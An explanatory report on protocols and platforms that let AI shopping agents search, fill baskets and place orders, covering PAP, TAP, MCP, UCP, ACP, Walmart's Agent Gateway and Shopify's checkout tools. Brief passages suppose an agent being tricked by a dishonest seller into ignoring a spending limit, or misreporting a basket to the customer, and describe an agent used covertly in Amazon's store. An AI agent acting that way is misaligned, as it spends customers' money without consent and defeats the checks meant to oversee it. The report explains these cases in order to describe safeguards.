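A thief who takes over the customer's account with the agent's maker causes a similar problem, because the agent is genuine and its keys are valid, but it now acts for the thief. PAP makes this worse in one respect. The access that the customer granted continues until someone revokes it, so the thief may find the agent already signed in to a dozen shops. If the thief steals the agent's private key instead, another program can pose as that agent under TAP until shops stop accepting the key.

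A shop can use both protocols together, TAP to let the agent through its bot defences and PAP to sign the customer in. But an agent using PAP already proves that it holds a key, so TAP mostly adds Visa's judgement that the agent deserves trust. That judgement is valuable to a small shop that can't vet agents itself. A large retailer may prefer to make its own decisions, as Walmart does by approving the agents that use its gateway.

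### Who gains from an open standard

PAP's sponsors argue that the present situation is bad for everyone. A company can block an agent, or the agent can sign in as the customer and do anything the customer can. As agents become more common, companies work harder to detect them, and agents work harder to avoid detection. PAP offers choices between those extremes, and a company can begin with its existing website or API. Customers can use any agent the company allows. The specification is free to use under the open-source Apache License 2.0.

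Neely, an adviser on technology governance, agrees that an open standard is better than a dozen private ones, but objects that a protocol can be free to adopt and still costly to depend on. Neely thinks the money goes to the companies that run discovery, choose the default permissions or watch the sessions, and that much depends on which company is liable for mistakes. The defaults matter because most customers will accept whatever the sign-in page recommends. A company that watches sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see, and could use them to target advertising or charge some customers more.

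Neely was responding to the October 6 announcement, and the published design weakens part of the objection. No single company runs discovery, because each business keeps the file on its own website. Each business also decides which permissions to offer, and the customer grants them on that business's page.

The point about defaults has proved more accurate. Shopify now publishes the file for all its shops, and most merchants will probably never edit it. If so, Shopify's choices become the rules for a large part of online retail, even though every merchant can choose differently.

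The concern about sessions applies most to the makers of personal agents. PAP gives a customer a different ID at each shop, so the shops cannot easily combine what they know. But Meta runs Muse and could see its visits to all of them. Meta would have this advantage even if Muse clicked through ordinary web pages, though PAP may increase it by letting Muse into more accounts. Businesses also get a fuller view of each visit than before, which the sponsors offer as a reason to join.

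Neely also warns that businesses could lose out even if they pay no fees. If an agent compares every shop's detergent in seconds, brand and loyalty matter less, and the shop risks only filling orders for someone else's customers. A shop that refuses agents avoids this only while its customers are willing to do their own shopping.

Neely advises businesses to ask who governs the standard and whether anyone can change the terms without notice. The open licence helps a little, because a dissatisfied company may copy the specification and alter it. But an altered version is useless to a shop unless personal agents support it, and Meta decides what Muse supports. Neely also advises businesses to ask whether an uncertified agent can still reach them. Under PAP, each company decides this for itself, while a shop that admits only agents with a valid TAP signature leaves the decision to Visa.

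## How Walmart's Agent Gateway uses the Model Context Protocol

After a shop has recognised an agent and signed in its customer, the agent still needs a way to search for detergent and order it. Walmart's Agent Gateway provides this through an MCP server, which offers a company's tools and data to agents over MCP. A tool is a function an agent can call, such as a product search. Anthropic designed MCP for tools of every kind, including calendars and databases, so the protocol defines how an agent calls a tool but has no rules about shopping, and Walmart has to supply its own.

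### How an agent finds and calls a tool

MCP connects a client, which is part of the agent's software, to the shop's server. The AI model chooses which tool to use and what to request, and the client sends the request to the server and returns the reply to the model.

The client first sends a `tools/list` message to get a list of the available tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool. If a shop adds a tool for returns, agents can start using it the same day without their makers writing any new code.

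A server can also attach hints to a tool, for example that the tool only reads data, or that calling it twice has the same effect as calling it once. The MCP specification warns clients not to rely on these hints unless they trust the server, because a dishonest shop could label a purchase as a harmless search.

To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs. The example below uses MCP's message format, but the tool name and product fields are made up.

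```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_products",
    "arguments": { "query": "laundry detergent", "max_price": 20 }
  }
}
```

A shortened reply could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "2 products found" }],
    "structuredContent": {
      "products": [
        { "id": "D204", "name": "Detergent, 100 oz bottle", "price": 18.50 },
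        { "id": "D377", "name": "Detergent, 96 oz refill pouch", "price": 15.25 }
      ]
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The client uses the `id` to match the reply to its request, which matters when several searches are running at once. `content` holds text for the model to read, and `structuredContent` holds data that software can sort or add up. The agent still has to identify the cheaper product as a refill pouch.

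If the client calls a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns an error code. If the tool exists but the detergent has sold out, the server can send an ordinary reply with `isError` set to true and an explanation. The model can then read the explanation and look for another brand.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a shop may let anyone search without signing in. When a call needs the customer's account, the server refuses it and points the client to the sign-in server. The customer signs in there through OAuth, and the client attaches the resulting token to every later request. The token works only at the server the client requested it for, so a copycat shop cannot collect one and use it at the real shop.

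If an agent with permission only to read orders tries to place one, the server can refuse the request and name the missing permission. The client then asks the customer for it.

MCP also lets a server ask the customer a question during a task, a feature the specification calls elicitation. In the version dated November 25, 2025, the server can send the customer to a web page for anything sensitive, so that a password or card number does not pass through the agent. A shop could use elicitation to ask about the $62 basket, but support is optional, and an agent without it cannot show the question. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the messages do not prove to the shop that the agent asked anyone.

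### What MCP leaves each shop to define

MCP doesn't define a standard basket, order, refund or spending limit. A tool's schema might require `quantity` to be a whole number, but the shop decides what happens when an agent sends one. The two imaginary shops below both follow MCP.

| What the agent wants | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Put two bottles in the basket | `add_to_cart` adds two to whatever is there | `set_basket` replaces the whole basket |
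| Read a price | `18.50`, in dollars before tax | `1998`, in cents including tax |
| Place an order | One call | One call for a quote, another to accept it |
| Return an item | `start_return`, with a reason | No tool, only a link to a web page |

An agent that treats Shop B like Shop A will make mistakes. If it calls `set_basket` with only the dishwasher tablets, it removes the detergent and paper towels. A clear tool description should prevent this, and a strong model will usually read it correctly. But the agent has to work out the differences at every new shop, as agents did at the four test shops Steiner and colleagues built. A wrong guess during checkout costs money.

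The `id` links a request to its reply, but it does not show that a second $62 order is a retry of the first. The shop needs its own way to recognise repeated orders, such as an order reference that the agent sends both times.

MCP also lets each shop decide what a product listing contains. PYMNTS reports that only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read. If the rest set up MCP servers, agents could reach their listings quickly, but the listings would still be poor. UCP, which can run over MCP, supplies common definitions for much of what a shop would otherwise have to define itself.

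Shops choose their own permissions too. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops that want agents to check out directly, suggests some:

| Permission | What it allows | Mastercard's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| `cart:read` | View the basket | Low |
| `orders:read` | View order history and status | Medium |
| `profile:read` | Read saved addresses and preferences | Medium |
| `returns:read` | View the status and history of returns | Medium |
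| `returns:initiate` | Ask for a return or refund | High |
| `checkout` | Complete a purchase | High |

A shop could adopt this list, but MCP does not require it, and another shop could put everything under a single permission called `shopping`. The `checkout` permission also has the same weakness as write access in PAP's first draft. It covers a $62 basket as well as a $40 one, so something else has to enforce the customer's $50 limit.

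The Agentic AI Foundation recommends putting the spending limit in the agent's wallet, the software that pays for things on the user's behalf. The wallet checks each price against the user's budget and creates a proof of payment only if it approves the charge. The foundation's recommendation is meant for small charges, such as a fee for looking up data, but the same approach would work for groceries. The limit can also cover every seller the wallet pays.

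Walmart plans to keep the limit in the customer's Walmart account instead. The limit would then cover only Walmart and Sam's Club, its warehouse chain, but enforcing it wouldn't depend on the agent. If the agent loses track of the $50 limit, or a dishonest seller tricks it into ignoring the limit, Walmart's check would still block an order that would exceed it. MCP's messages also don't need to include the limit, because Walmart can look it up when the agent tries to order.

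### Which agents can use the gateway

*Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's report, describes the gateway as a new MCP server through which approved agents can search Walmart's online stock and buy from it. It serves Walmart and Sam's Club. *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (虎嗅网, 2026), from a Chinese business news site, adds that agents can fill a basket and track deliveries. Returns go through Walmart's usual process.

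An agent that supports MCP still needs Walmart's permission to use the gateway. Companies and developers can request access to the beta on Walmart's website, and Walmart decides which of them to invite. On the day of Walmart's announcement, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, an agent that can make online purchases with its user's approval. Duet would presumably need an invitation like any other agent, even though Anthropic created MCP.

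It is not clear which agents have been through this process. Reuters named OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse as examples of assistants that can connect through the gateway. But Walmart already had shopping integrations with all three, and Rijo notes that Walmart's announcement lists them among the places where it sells. So a Muse user who buys from Walmart may be using the older integration. If Muse moves to the gateway, far more people could use the gateway, since Muse had passed 10 million downloads by October 21, according to an estimate that The Straits Times cites.

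Retailers differ on which outside agents they will admit. 虎嗅网 cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 42% of companies planned to let any qualifying outside agent find their products, 32% would accept only agents they had chosen, and 6% would block agents. Walmart's invitation-only gateway fits the second approach, at least during the beta. Home Depot's approach looks more open. Its chief information officer, Angie Brown, said that it would admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and PYMNTS reports that the company was discussing with Meta how Muse should do so. Small developers can work towards Home Depot's published condition, but they cannot use Walmart's gateway unless Walmart invites them.

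### What an approved agent can see

According to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026), agents will not be able to see payment-card information or change the payment method. An order through the gateway presumably goes on a card the customer has already saved with Walmart. A leak at the agent's maker would then expose no card number, and a hijacked agent could not switch to another saved card with a higher limit. It could still charge purchases to the current card, so the customer also needs approvals or a spending limit.

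Walmart also wants to keep the customer's purchase history away from agents. It says an agent may be able to find a customer's familiar items without access to their broader shopping history. Walmart's server could, for example, look up the history itself. The agent would ask for "the usual detergent", and the server would return one product instead of three years of orders.

This protects old orders well, but the agent can still identify the customer's usual detergent and has information about every order it places. After a few months of doing a household's shopping, it will have information about most of what the household buys, and its maker may have it too. The protection lasts only for purchases the customer made before using the agent or still makes without it.

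A shop that can tell an agent from a person could charge them different prices. EconoTimes reports that agents will see the same prices as people, with offers and fees shown before purchase. "We price products, not people," Walmart said. Anyone with an approved agent could check whether the prices match by comparing the agent's price with the website's at the same time and for the same address.

### One profile for each agent

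An Agent Profile is Walmart's record of one agent's permissions, spending limit and orders within a customer's account. Setup starts in the agent's app when the agent first shops through the gateway. Walmart automatically creates a profile for the agent, and the customer links it by signing in to their Walmart account, so they do not have to give the agent a password.

A customer with two approved agents would have two profiles, each with its own orders and settings, so the customer could see which agent placed an unexpected order.

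Each profile either requires the customer to approve every purchase or lets the agent buy within a spending limit the customer chooses. EconoTimes reports that requiring approval will be the default.

Most people will probably leave that setting alone. 虎嗅网 cites a Gartner survey of American consumers in which only 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision, even for low-risk household goods, while 31% were willing to let it narrow down the choices. A customer who approves every order saves less time, but the agent still searches for products and fills the basket.

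Where the request for approval appears also matters. If Walmart shows it on its own page or app, the customer sees the basket as Walmart recorded it. If the request appears only in the agent's chat, the customer depends on the agent's description, which may be wrong in the cases where approval is most useful. For example, an agent that has misread the pack size will repeat the mistake when it asks for approval.

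Walmart may ask the customer for another confirmation even when an order is within the spending limit. This could catch an unusual purchase, such as a $45 gift card from an agent that normally buys detergent. But customers also can't count on the agent to finish a small order unattended. If the request arrives while the customer is asleep, the order may have to wait until morning.

A customer can revoke the agent's access or delete its profile at any time. Because the control is in the Walmart account, it works even if the agent's maker has been hacked or does not respond. It would not cancel an order the agent has already placed. It also would not stop an agent that still has the customer's password from an earlier arrangement, so that customer should change the password as well.

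The same problem applies to agents that never use the gateway. A profile is created when an agent shops through the gateway, so an agent that operates the website with the customer's login would have no profile, no separate order record and no limit. The customer's protection therefore depends on the agent's route, which the customer may not know.

Reuters reported that the profiles will be available to all Walmart account holders, including those without a Walmart+ subscription. David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, wrote that the tools instilled confidence in a shopping process that is still "experimental".

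### The $62 basket under a $50 limit

By default, the customer in the running example gets a request to approve or reject the $62 basket. A $50 limit lets the agent place orders up to that amount without asking, so the $62 basket still needs the customer's approval.

MCP has no standard reply for an order over the limit, so what happens next will depend on how Walmart builds its tools. The server could reject the order with an explanation, or hold the basket and ask the customer to approve it. If it rejects the order, the agent might ask the customer whether to raise the limit, or it might remove the $15 dishwasher tablets to bring the total down to $47. Removing them obeys the limit but leaves the customer without tablets. Walmart at least knows the final total, which is the right number to check if the limit includes tax and delivery.

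Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples of a limit, but has not specified whether a limit applies per order or per period. The distinction makes a large difference once an agent places more than one order.

| Orders by the agent | $50 per order | $50 per week | $50 in total, until the customer renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62 at once | Over the limit | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| $31 on Monday, $31 on Thursday | Both allowed | Second order over | Second order over |
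| $31 this week, $31 next week | Both allowed | Both allowed | Second order over |

A per-order limit does not cap what the agent can spend over time. The agent could place ten $49 orders, for a total of $490, without asking for approval, unless Walmart's extra confirmations stopped them. A faulty agent that kept reordering paper towels could run up a large bill in a day.

Some evidence suggests that the limit is a running total. 虎嗅网 writes that access stops once the agent has used up the limit, which makes sense only if orders are added together. Walmart also compares setting up a profile to adding a cardholder to a credit card, where a limit normally applies to the balance and not to each purchase. But the lowest example limit, $50, is very little for a household's monthly groceries, so it fits a single order or a short period better. None of this settles the question, and a customer who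 sets up a profile should check how the limit works before relying on it.

With a running total, Walmart would have to decide whether the agent can spend $20 again after the customer returns $20 of tablets. Each agent's profile has its own limit, so two agents with $50 limits could spend $100 between them. A customer who wants to cap the household's total spending would have to divide the cap between the agents.

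### Walmart's rules and what gets an agent blocked

Walmart introduced terms for AI agents together with the gateway. The terms apply at both Walmart and Sam's Club, and if an agent breaks them, Walmart can block it from the site as well as the gateway. The best-documented restrictions cover card details and payment methods.

Walmart can enforce these restrictions inside the gateway by not offering any tool that returns card details or edits payment methods. On the website, an agent signed in as the customer may be able to open the same account pages as the customer, so the restrictions work there only if the agent obeys them or Walmart catches it breaking them.

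The gateway also makes it much easier to block an agent. Walmart knows which agent sent each request, so it can block one without affecting the others. A program in a browser may look like any other visitor. Amazon has had this problem with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. In a letter on October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyers accused Perplexity of using Comet covertly in Amazon's store and demanded that the company stop and identify its agents. Amazon sued the following month. In September 2026, Amazon also blocked Muse, whose users saw a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use.

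A block harms customers as well as the agent's maker. If Walmart blocked an agent because of something it did in a few accounts, everyone who used that agent for groceries would lose it at the same time, including people whose orders had gone well. They could still shop on the website themselves, but to keep using an agent they would have to set up another approved one and choose its settings again.

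### Whether Agent Profiles launched in November

*Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) reported on October 22 that the profiles would arrive "sometime in the next month", or by about November 21, just before the busiest shopping days of the year. A week after that report, PYMNTS still gave November as the launch month. On November 16, 虎嗅网 wrote that Walmart was preparing to launch the profiles.

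No known report confirms that the profiles had launched by December 5. They may have launched quietly. Because a profile appears only when an agent first uses the gateway, a customer whose agent has no invitation would notice no change in their account. Large retailers also tend to avoid major software changes around Thanksgiving, which could explain a delay, but there is no evidence that Walmart postponed anything.

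| Part | Documented by early December 2026 | Announced or still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Gateway | Walmart has a page where developers can request access to an invitation-only beta | Which agents Walmart has approved, and whether any has completed an order through the gateway |
| Use of MCP | Press reports describe the gateway as an MCP server | The names and inputs of its tools |
| Agent Profiles | Walmart has described the settings and how a customer links an agent | The launch itself |
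| Spending limit | Walmart has given three example amounts | Whether the limit applies per order or over a period, and whether it includes tax and delivery |
| Card details and prices | Walmart has promised to hide card details and charge agents the same prices as people | Independent tests of either promise |
| Rules for agents | Walmart has introduced terms and said that it may block agents that break them | Any case of an agent blocked under the new terms |

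The features do not seem to have changed since October 21. The description in 虎嗅网 matches the original announcement, except that it describes the spending limit more definitely. Outsiders cannot easily check how the gateway works, because only invited developers can connect to it. A customer whose agent has been invited could learn from a single order where the request for approval appears and whether the order shows up under the agent's own profile.

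## How Shopify and the checkout protocols turn a basket into an order

An agent can connect to two shops over MCP and still misread one of them, because each shop chooses its own definitions of terms such as "price" and "basket". The checkout protocols UCP and ACP each set these definitions in advance, so an agent that can use one shop's checkout can also use another's under the same protocol. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for many merchants, uses UCP for the tools that now let agents place orders.

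### What UCP fixes

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* (August 25, 2026 version) settles the points where the two imaginary MCP shops described earlier differed.

| Question | UCP's answer |
|---|---|
| How does a shop write a price? | As a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, so $18.50 is `1850` |
| Where do tax, delivery and discounts go? | On separate labelled lines, with discounts as negative amounts |
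| What will the customer pay? | The amount on the single line labelled `total` |
| What does an update do? | It replaces the whole checkout |
| How does an agent place the order? | With a separate call to complete the checkout |

The shop's figures are final. The agent's app has to show every line in the sequence the shop sent, and may not substitute its own sum. It may add up the lines as a check, but if they do not match the total, it must not complete the purchase without involving the customer.

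An agent can still make mistakes under these rules. An update replaces the whole checkout, so an agent can delete the delivery address by leaving it out when correcting the email address. The imaginary Shop B's basket tool had the same problem, but with UCP, developers can guard against it once for all shops.

UCP also has strict rules about quantities. Suppose a supplier sells screws by the kilogram and an agent asks for 2.75 pounds. The supplier may convert this to 1.25 kilograms and tell the agent, or reject the request. It may not silently read the number as 2.75 kilograms, which would more than double the order.

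UCP did not support ordering by weight until August, when it arrived with a set of grocery features. According to the slides in Handa's *Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026), the January release covered checkout, payment and orders, and the April release added catalogues, carts and account linking. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reports that the August release was not fully compatible with earlier ones, so some shops have to change their data formats before they can adopt it. Google and Shopify are permanent members of the council that governs UCP. Stripe, which helped create the rival ACP, joined the council in April.

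### How an agent and a shop settle on shared features

A shop that supports UCP publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website, `/.well-known/ucp`. The profile lists the shop's features, how to reach them, and how the shop takes payment. This is a shortened version of the sample profile in the Universal Commerce Protocol's specification, with descriptions in place of some details:

```json
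{
  "ucp": {
    "version": "2026-08-25",
    "services": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping": [
        { "transport": "mcp", "endpoint": "(address of the shop's MCP server)" }
      ]
    },
    "capabilities": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout": "(versions the shop supports)",
      "dev.ucp.shopping.fulfillment": "(versions, and a note that this extends checkout)",
      "dev.ucp.shopping.discount": "(versions, and a note that this extends checkout)"
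    },
    "payment_handlers": "(ways to pay that the shop accepts)"
  }
}
```

UCP calls each feature a capability, and some capabilities extend others. For example, `fulfillment`, which covers delivery, extends checkout. Each capability's name begins with a web domain written backwards, and an agent must reject the capability if its technical definition comes from an unrelated domain. This prevents a company from passing off its own rules as UCP's.

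The agent's app has a profile too, and sends the profile's address with every request. The shop fetches the profile and compares the two lists:

1. It keeps the capabilities that appear on both lists.
2. For each one, it picks the latest version that both sides support, and drops the capability if there is none.
3. It drops any extension that has lost the capability it extends.

Here is how that might turn out:

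| Capability | Shop | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | August version | April and August versions | August version |
| Delivery | August version | August version | August version |
| Discounts | August version | Not supported | Dropped |
| Order updates | Not supported | August version | Dropped |

This agent could buy the detergent and have it delivered, but it couldn't enter the customer's discount code. If it supported only the April version of checkout, it and the shop would share no version of checkout, and delivery would be unavailable too. The shop would return an error, ideally with a link to its ordinary website.

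Shopify announced that its shops now support the August version of UCP, but that their set of capabilities had not changed. An agent therefore has to check a shop's list of capabilities, not just its version date, to learn whether the shop offers any of the new features.

### The six states of a checkout

The agent opens a checkout by sending the items, and the shop replies with a status. UCP defines six.

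| Status | Meaning | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong | Reads the shop's messages and sends a correction |
| `requires_escalation` | The shop needs the customer | Fixes what it can, then sends the customer to the shop's page |
| `ready_for_complete` | The shop has all the information it needs | Gets the customer's confirmation and completes the checkout |
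| `complete_in_progress` | The shop has accepted the request and is processing the order | Waits and checks the status |
| `completed` | The order exists | Reads the order number |
| `canceled` | The checkout has expired or is no longer valid | Starts again if necessary |

A checkout expires after six hours unless the shop sets another time.

When something is wrong, the shop's message includes a severity, which indicates whether the agent can fix the problem. A badly formatted phone number is `recoverable`, so the agent corrects it and tries again. If the shop needs something its API cannot collect, the severity is `requires_buyer_input`. If the shop has all the details but a person must approve the order, it is `requires_buyer_review`. The specification's example is a shop that requires extra verification for orders over $500. In both cases the shop supplies a `continue_url`, a link to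 its own checkout page, where the basket should already be filled in.

A shop can require that a product warning, such as one about allergies, appear next to the product and stay visible. An app that cannot show it that way also has to send the customer to the shop's page. A voice-only assistant would presumably have to do this for every product with such a warning.

Even when a checkout is `ready_for_complete`, the AI model may not normally place the order. It has to hand over to what the specification calls a "trusted and deterministic UI", a screen produced by ordinary software, where the customer reviews the details and places the order. This protects the customer if the agent misreports the basket. For example, if the agent has added twelve boxes of tablets but said in the chat that there are two, the screen should still show twelve.

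UCP does not let an agent buy unattended under a $50 limit unless the checkout supports AP2 mandates, which can prove what the customer authorised. Without mandates, the checkout has no field for the limit, and the customer has to confirm a $40 basket as well as a $62 one.

To place the order, the app sends the shop a request with a key used only for this purchase. If the connection drops, the app first looks up the checkout's status. If the status does not show whether the shop processed the request, the app may resend the request with the same key, so the shop can recognise it as a repeat. This greatly reduces the risk of buying everything twice.

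The shop confirms the purchase with an order number and a link to the order, and must also email the customer. After that, the checkout cannot change. According to Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP*, an agent can then receive updates about delivery, returns and refunds, or look up the order when the customer asks where it is.

### UCP over MCP

UCP defines what the messages of a purchase contain, but a shop can choose how to carry them. It can use MCP, an ordinary web API, A2A, or a checkout embedded in the agent's app. Over MCP, each of the five checkout operations becomes one tool: `create_checkout`, `get_checkout`, `update_checkout`, `complete_checkout` and `cancel_checkout`. A request to start buying the detergent could look like this:

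```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_checkout",
    "arguments": {
      "meta": {
        "ucp-agent": { "profile": "(address of the agent's profile)" }
      },
      "checkout": {
        "currency": "USD",
        "line_items": [{ "item": { "id": "D204" }, "quantity": 1 }]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outer layer is the same `tools/call` message that any MCP tool uses. UCP defines the tool's name and everything inside `arguments`. An agent that supports MCP but not UCP could read the tool's description, but it would lack the profile that every UCP request must include.

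A shop can therefore use both MCP and UCP. Walmart's gateway could offer exactly these five tools, but whether it does is not public.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) also adds a way to protect the contents of an order. The April edition of its *Checkout Capability* for MCP describes a signature that covers a fingerprint of the whole message. If someone changed two bottles of detergent to twelve before the message reached the shop, the signature would no longer match. The signing scheme described earlier for recognising agents covers the page and the time, but not the basket. Apps do not have to sign UCP requests, though, because the protocol also accepts other ways of identifying an agent.

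### ACP after Instant Checkout

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* divides ACP into three parts: checkout, carts and product feeds, and passing a payment token to the shop. Checkout works much like UCP's, with the agent creating, updating and completing a session. An early version of Stripe's documentation lists five checkout statuses, each with a close match in UCP.

| ACP | Closest UCP status |
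|---|---|
| `not_ready_for_payment` | `incomplete` |
| `ready_for_payment` | `ready_for_complete` |
| `in_progress` | `complete_in_progress` |
| `completed` | `completed` |
| `canceled` | `canceled` |

ACP's list of statuses has nothing like `requires_escalation`, which UCP uses to send the customer to the shop's own page. That may be because ACP was first used for Instant Checkout, which was supposed to keep the whole purchase inside ChatGPT.

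Instant Checkout began with Etsy sellers in September 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), and OpenAI pulled back from it about six months later. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* attributes the retreat to problems with stock and payments. Retailers had not set stock aside for ChatGPT, so it showed products that had sold out or that retailers had never meant to sell there. Payments also require a lot of compliance work, and customers easily lose patience before an order is complete. These are an analyst's explanations, not OpenAI's. If they are right, a better protocol would have helped only a little. A protocol can report that an item has sold out, but retailers still have to keep accurate stock records and decide what to sell through the assistant.

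ChatGPT now uses ACP mainly to get product information, and shoppers there buy through retailers' own apps and checkouts. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reports that in March, Shopify told merchants that customers would be able to find and buy their products in ChatGPT through a Shopify feature. ACP's specification still includes checkout and payment, so other assistants can use them.

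### Shopify's tools before and after September 28

Shopify's browser tools at first let an agent search a shop's catalogue, fill a cart and take the customer to the checkout page with a tool named `proceed_to_checkout`. Shopify then added tools for the checkout page itself on September 28, 2026. In October it launched Shop MCP, a single server through which agents can shop at many merchants. Shopify also offers Checkout MCP for agents that run on their makers' servers.

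| | Checkout WebMCP | Checkout MCP | Shop MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | On the checkout page in the customer's browser | On each shop's own MCP endpoint | On a server that Shopify runs for all shops |
| Which agents can use it | Agents in Chromium-based browsers such as Chrome | Agents that log in or sign their requests | Any compatible agent, without an API key |
| Who places the order | The agent, after the customer confirms | Usually the customer, on the shop's page | The agent, after the customer confirms, if the customer has signed in with Shop; otherwise the customer |

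Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* lists five tools on the checkout page. `get_checkout` reads the checkout, `update_checkout` changes it and `complete_checkout` places the order. The other two move between the steps of a longer checkout or return to the shop. An agent can change the delivery address, choose a delivery option or enter a discount code, but it cannot change the items. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that the agent also cannot type in a new card. It can use a card the customer has saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's payment wallet. If there is no saved card, the customer picks the payment method. The customer must also complete any security check the bank asks for.

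Shopify also requires an agent's developers to "show the buyer the current order and total, and get their permission". Because this is an instruction to developers, a faulty agent may still skip the step.

Shopify recommends Checkout MCP for agents that do not run in a browser, but most can use it only to prepare an order. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* explains that most partners receive `requires_escalation` and a link for the customer. An agent needs Shopify's permission to complete the checkout itself.

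Shop MCP offers an easier route. Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* reported on October 14 that it has 17 tools and also covers stores outside Shopify. Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent* says that if the customer signs in with Shop, Shopify's shopping account, the agent can place the order once the customer has confirmed the total and chosen how to pay. According to EconoTimes, signing in also makes the customer's saved addresses available. A customer who does not sign in pays on the merchant's page.

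Whichever route the agent takes, the merchant remains the merchant of record, meaning the company that makes the sale, and Shopify provides the software.

### Merchants are in by default

Merchants did not have to turn on the browser checkout tools, and McSaveney found no documented way to turn them off. Shopify does not offer the tools for sales to businesses, checkouts embedded in other pages or mobile apps, or orders that include another shop's products. McSaveney reported in mid-October that Shopify's older three-page checkout offered the tools only to customers using Shop Pay. Shopify now lists a tool for moving through that checkout's steps, so coverage may have widened.

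Shopify also enrols merchants in new AI shopping channels by default. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) describes a default setting that shared eligible shops' products with Meta on launch day. Shopify let merchants change the settings for the ChatGPT channel. But a merchant that leaves every AI channel may still get orders from browser agents, because they use the merchant's ordinary website.

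Shopify argues that the tools are faster and more reliable than clicking. McSaveney describes a test on Shopify's own test shops in which an agent with the tools completed all 60 checkouts in about ten seconds each. An agent that clicked through the page took nearly three times as long and failed four times. The speed advantage is plausible and fits the results of Steiner and colleagues. Failures may be more common in real shops, because many merchants add pop-ups, age checks and offers of extra products. Adding an item through the tools can still open the merchant's panel of suggested extras, and the customer has to deal with anything the merchant's checkout add-ons require.

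There are figures for how widely these systems could reach, but they do not measure use by agents:

- Digital Commerce 360 counted 118 Shopify users among North America's top 2,000 online retailers in March 2026. That is about 6%, and it leaves out the smaller shops that Shopify is better known for.
- Handa reports more than 112 contributors to UCP since January. These are people who worked on the protocol, and the figure does not show how many shops use it.

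Browser agents are also still scarce in many countries. McSaveney notes that Google had announced its Chrome agent only for paying subscribers in the United States and India, so the tools were live in New Zealand's shops before many New Zealanders had an agent that could use them.

### The $62 basket at a Shopify shop

Suppose one Shopify shop sells the detergent for $18.50, the paper towels for $28.50 and the tablets for $15, and the agent has Shopify's permission to complete checkouts through Checkout MCP.

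The agent searches the catalogue and calls `create_cart` with the three products. It does not have to log in for this, and it can change the cart as often as the customer likes. The shop returns an estimated total of $62.

When the customer is ready, the agent calls `create_checkout` with the cart's ID, and the shop copies the items into the checkout. If the customer had a discount code, the agent has to send it again, because Shopify does not promise to carry it over. The agent then adds the customer's email and home address with `update_checkout`. The shop can now calculate $5 for delivery and $4.34 in tax, so the customer will pay $71.34.

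An ordinary delivery choice does not need the customer. If the shop offers standard and express delivery, the agent can pick one with another update and read the new total. But suppose this shop delivers heavy goods in two-hour windows, and the customer can choose a window only on its website. The shop's reply could then look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "requires_escalation",
  "currency": "USD",
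  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 6200 },
    { "type": "fulfillment", "display_text": "Delivery", "amount": 500 },
    { "type": "tax", "amount": 434 },
    { "type": "total", "amount": 7134 }
  ],
  "messages": [
    {
      "type": "error",
      "code": "schedule_delivery",
      "severity": "requires_buyer_input",
      "content": "Please choose a delivery window"
    }
  ],
  "continue_url": "(link to this basket on the shop's checkout page)"
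}
```

The agent may know that the customer is home on Tuesday morning, but it has no way to tell the shop. It sends the customer the link. Anyone with the link can open the checkout, so the agent should not post the link in a group chat. The customer opens the page, finds the three products already there, picks Tuesday morning and pays. When the agent next calls `get_checkout`, it should find the status `completed` and an order number.

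Without the delivery window, the checkout would have reached `ready_for_complete`. The agent's app would have shown the customer the $71.34 total, and after the customer confirmed it, the agent would have called `complete_checkout`.

If no single shop has everything, the purchase takes more work because Shop MCP creates a separate checkout for each merchant. Buying detergent from one shop and paper towels from another means approving two totals and probably paying two delivery charges.

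### One platform for many shops or a gateway for one retailer

A developer who builds an agent to use Shopify's tools can reach all the merchants Shopify covers, while the same work on Walmart's gateway reaches Walmart and Sam's Club. Walmart is large enough to make that worthwhile, but few other retailers are. A small shop with its own gateway would probably wait a long time for developers to support it.

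Walmart decides which agents may use the gateway at all, while Shopify lets almost any agent search and fill a cart but is stricter when the agent tries to place the order. Shopify's approach suits small developers better, because they can build a useful shopping assistant without an invitation, even if the customer has to complete the purchase.

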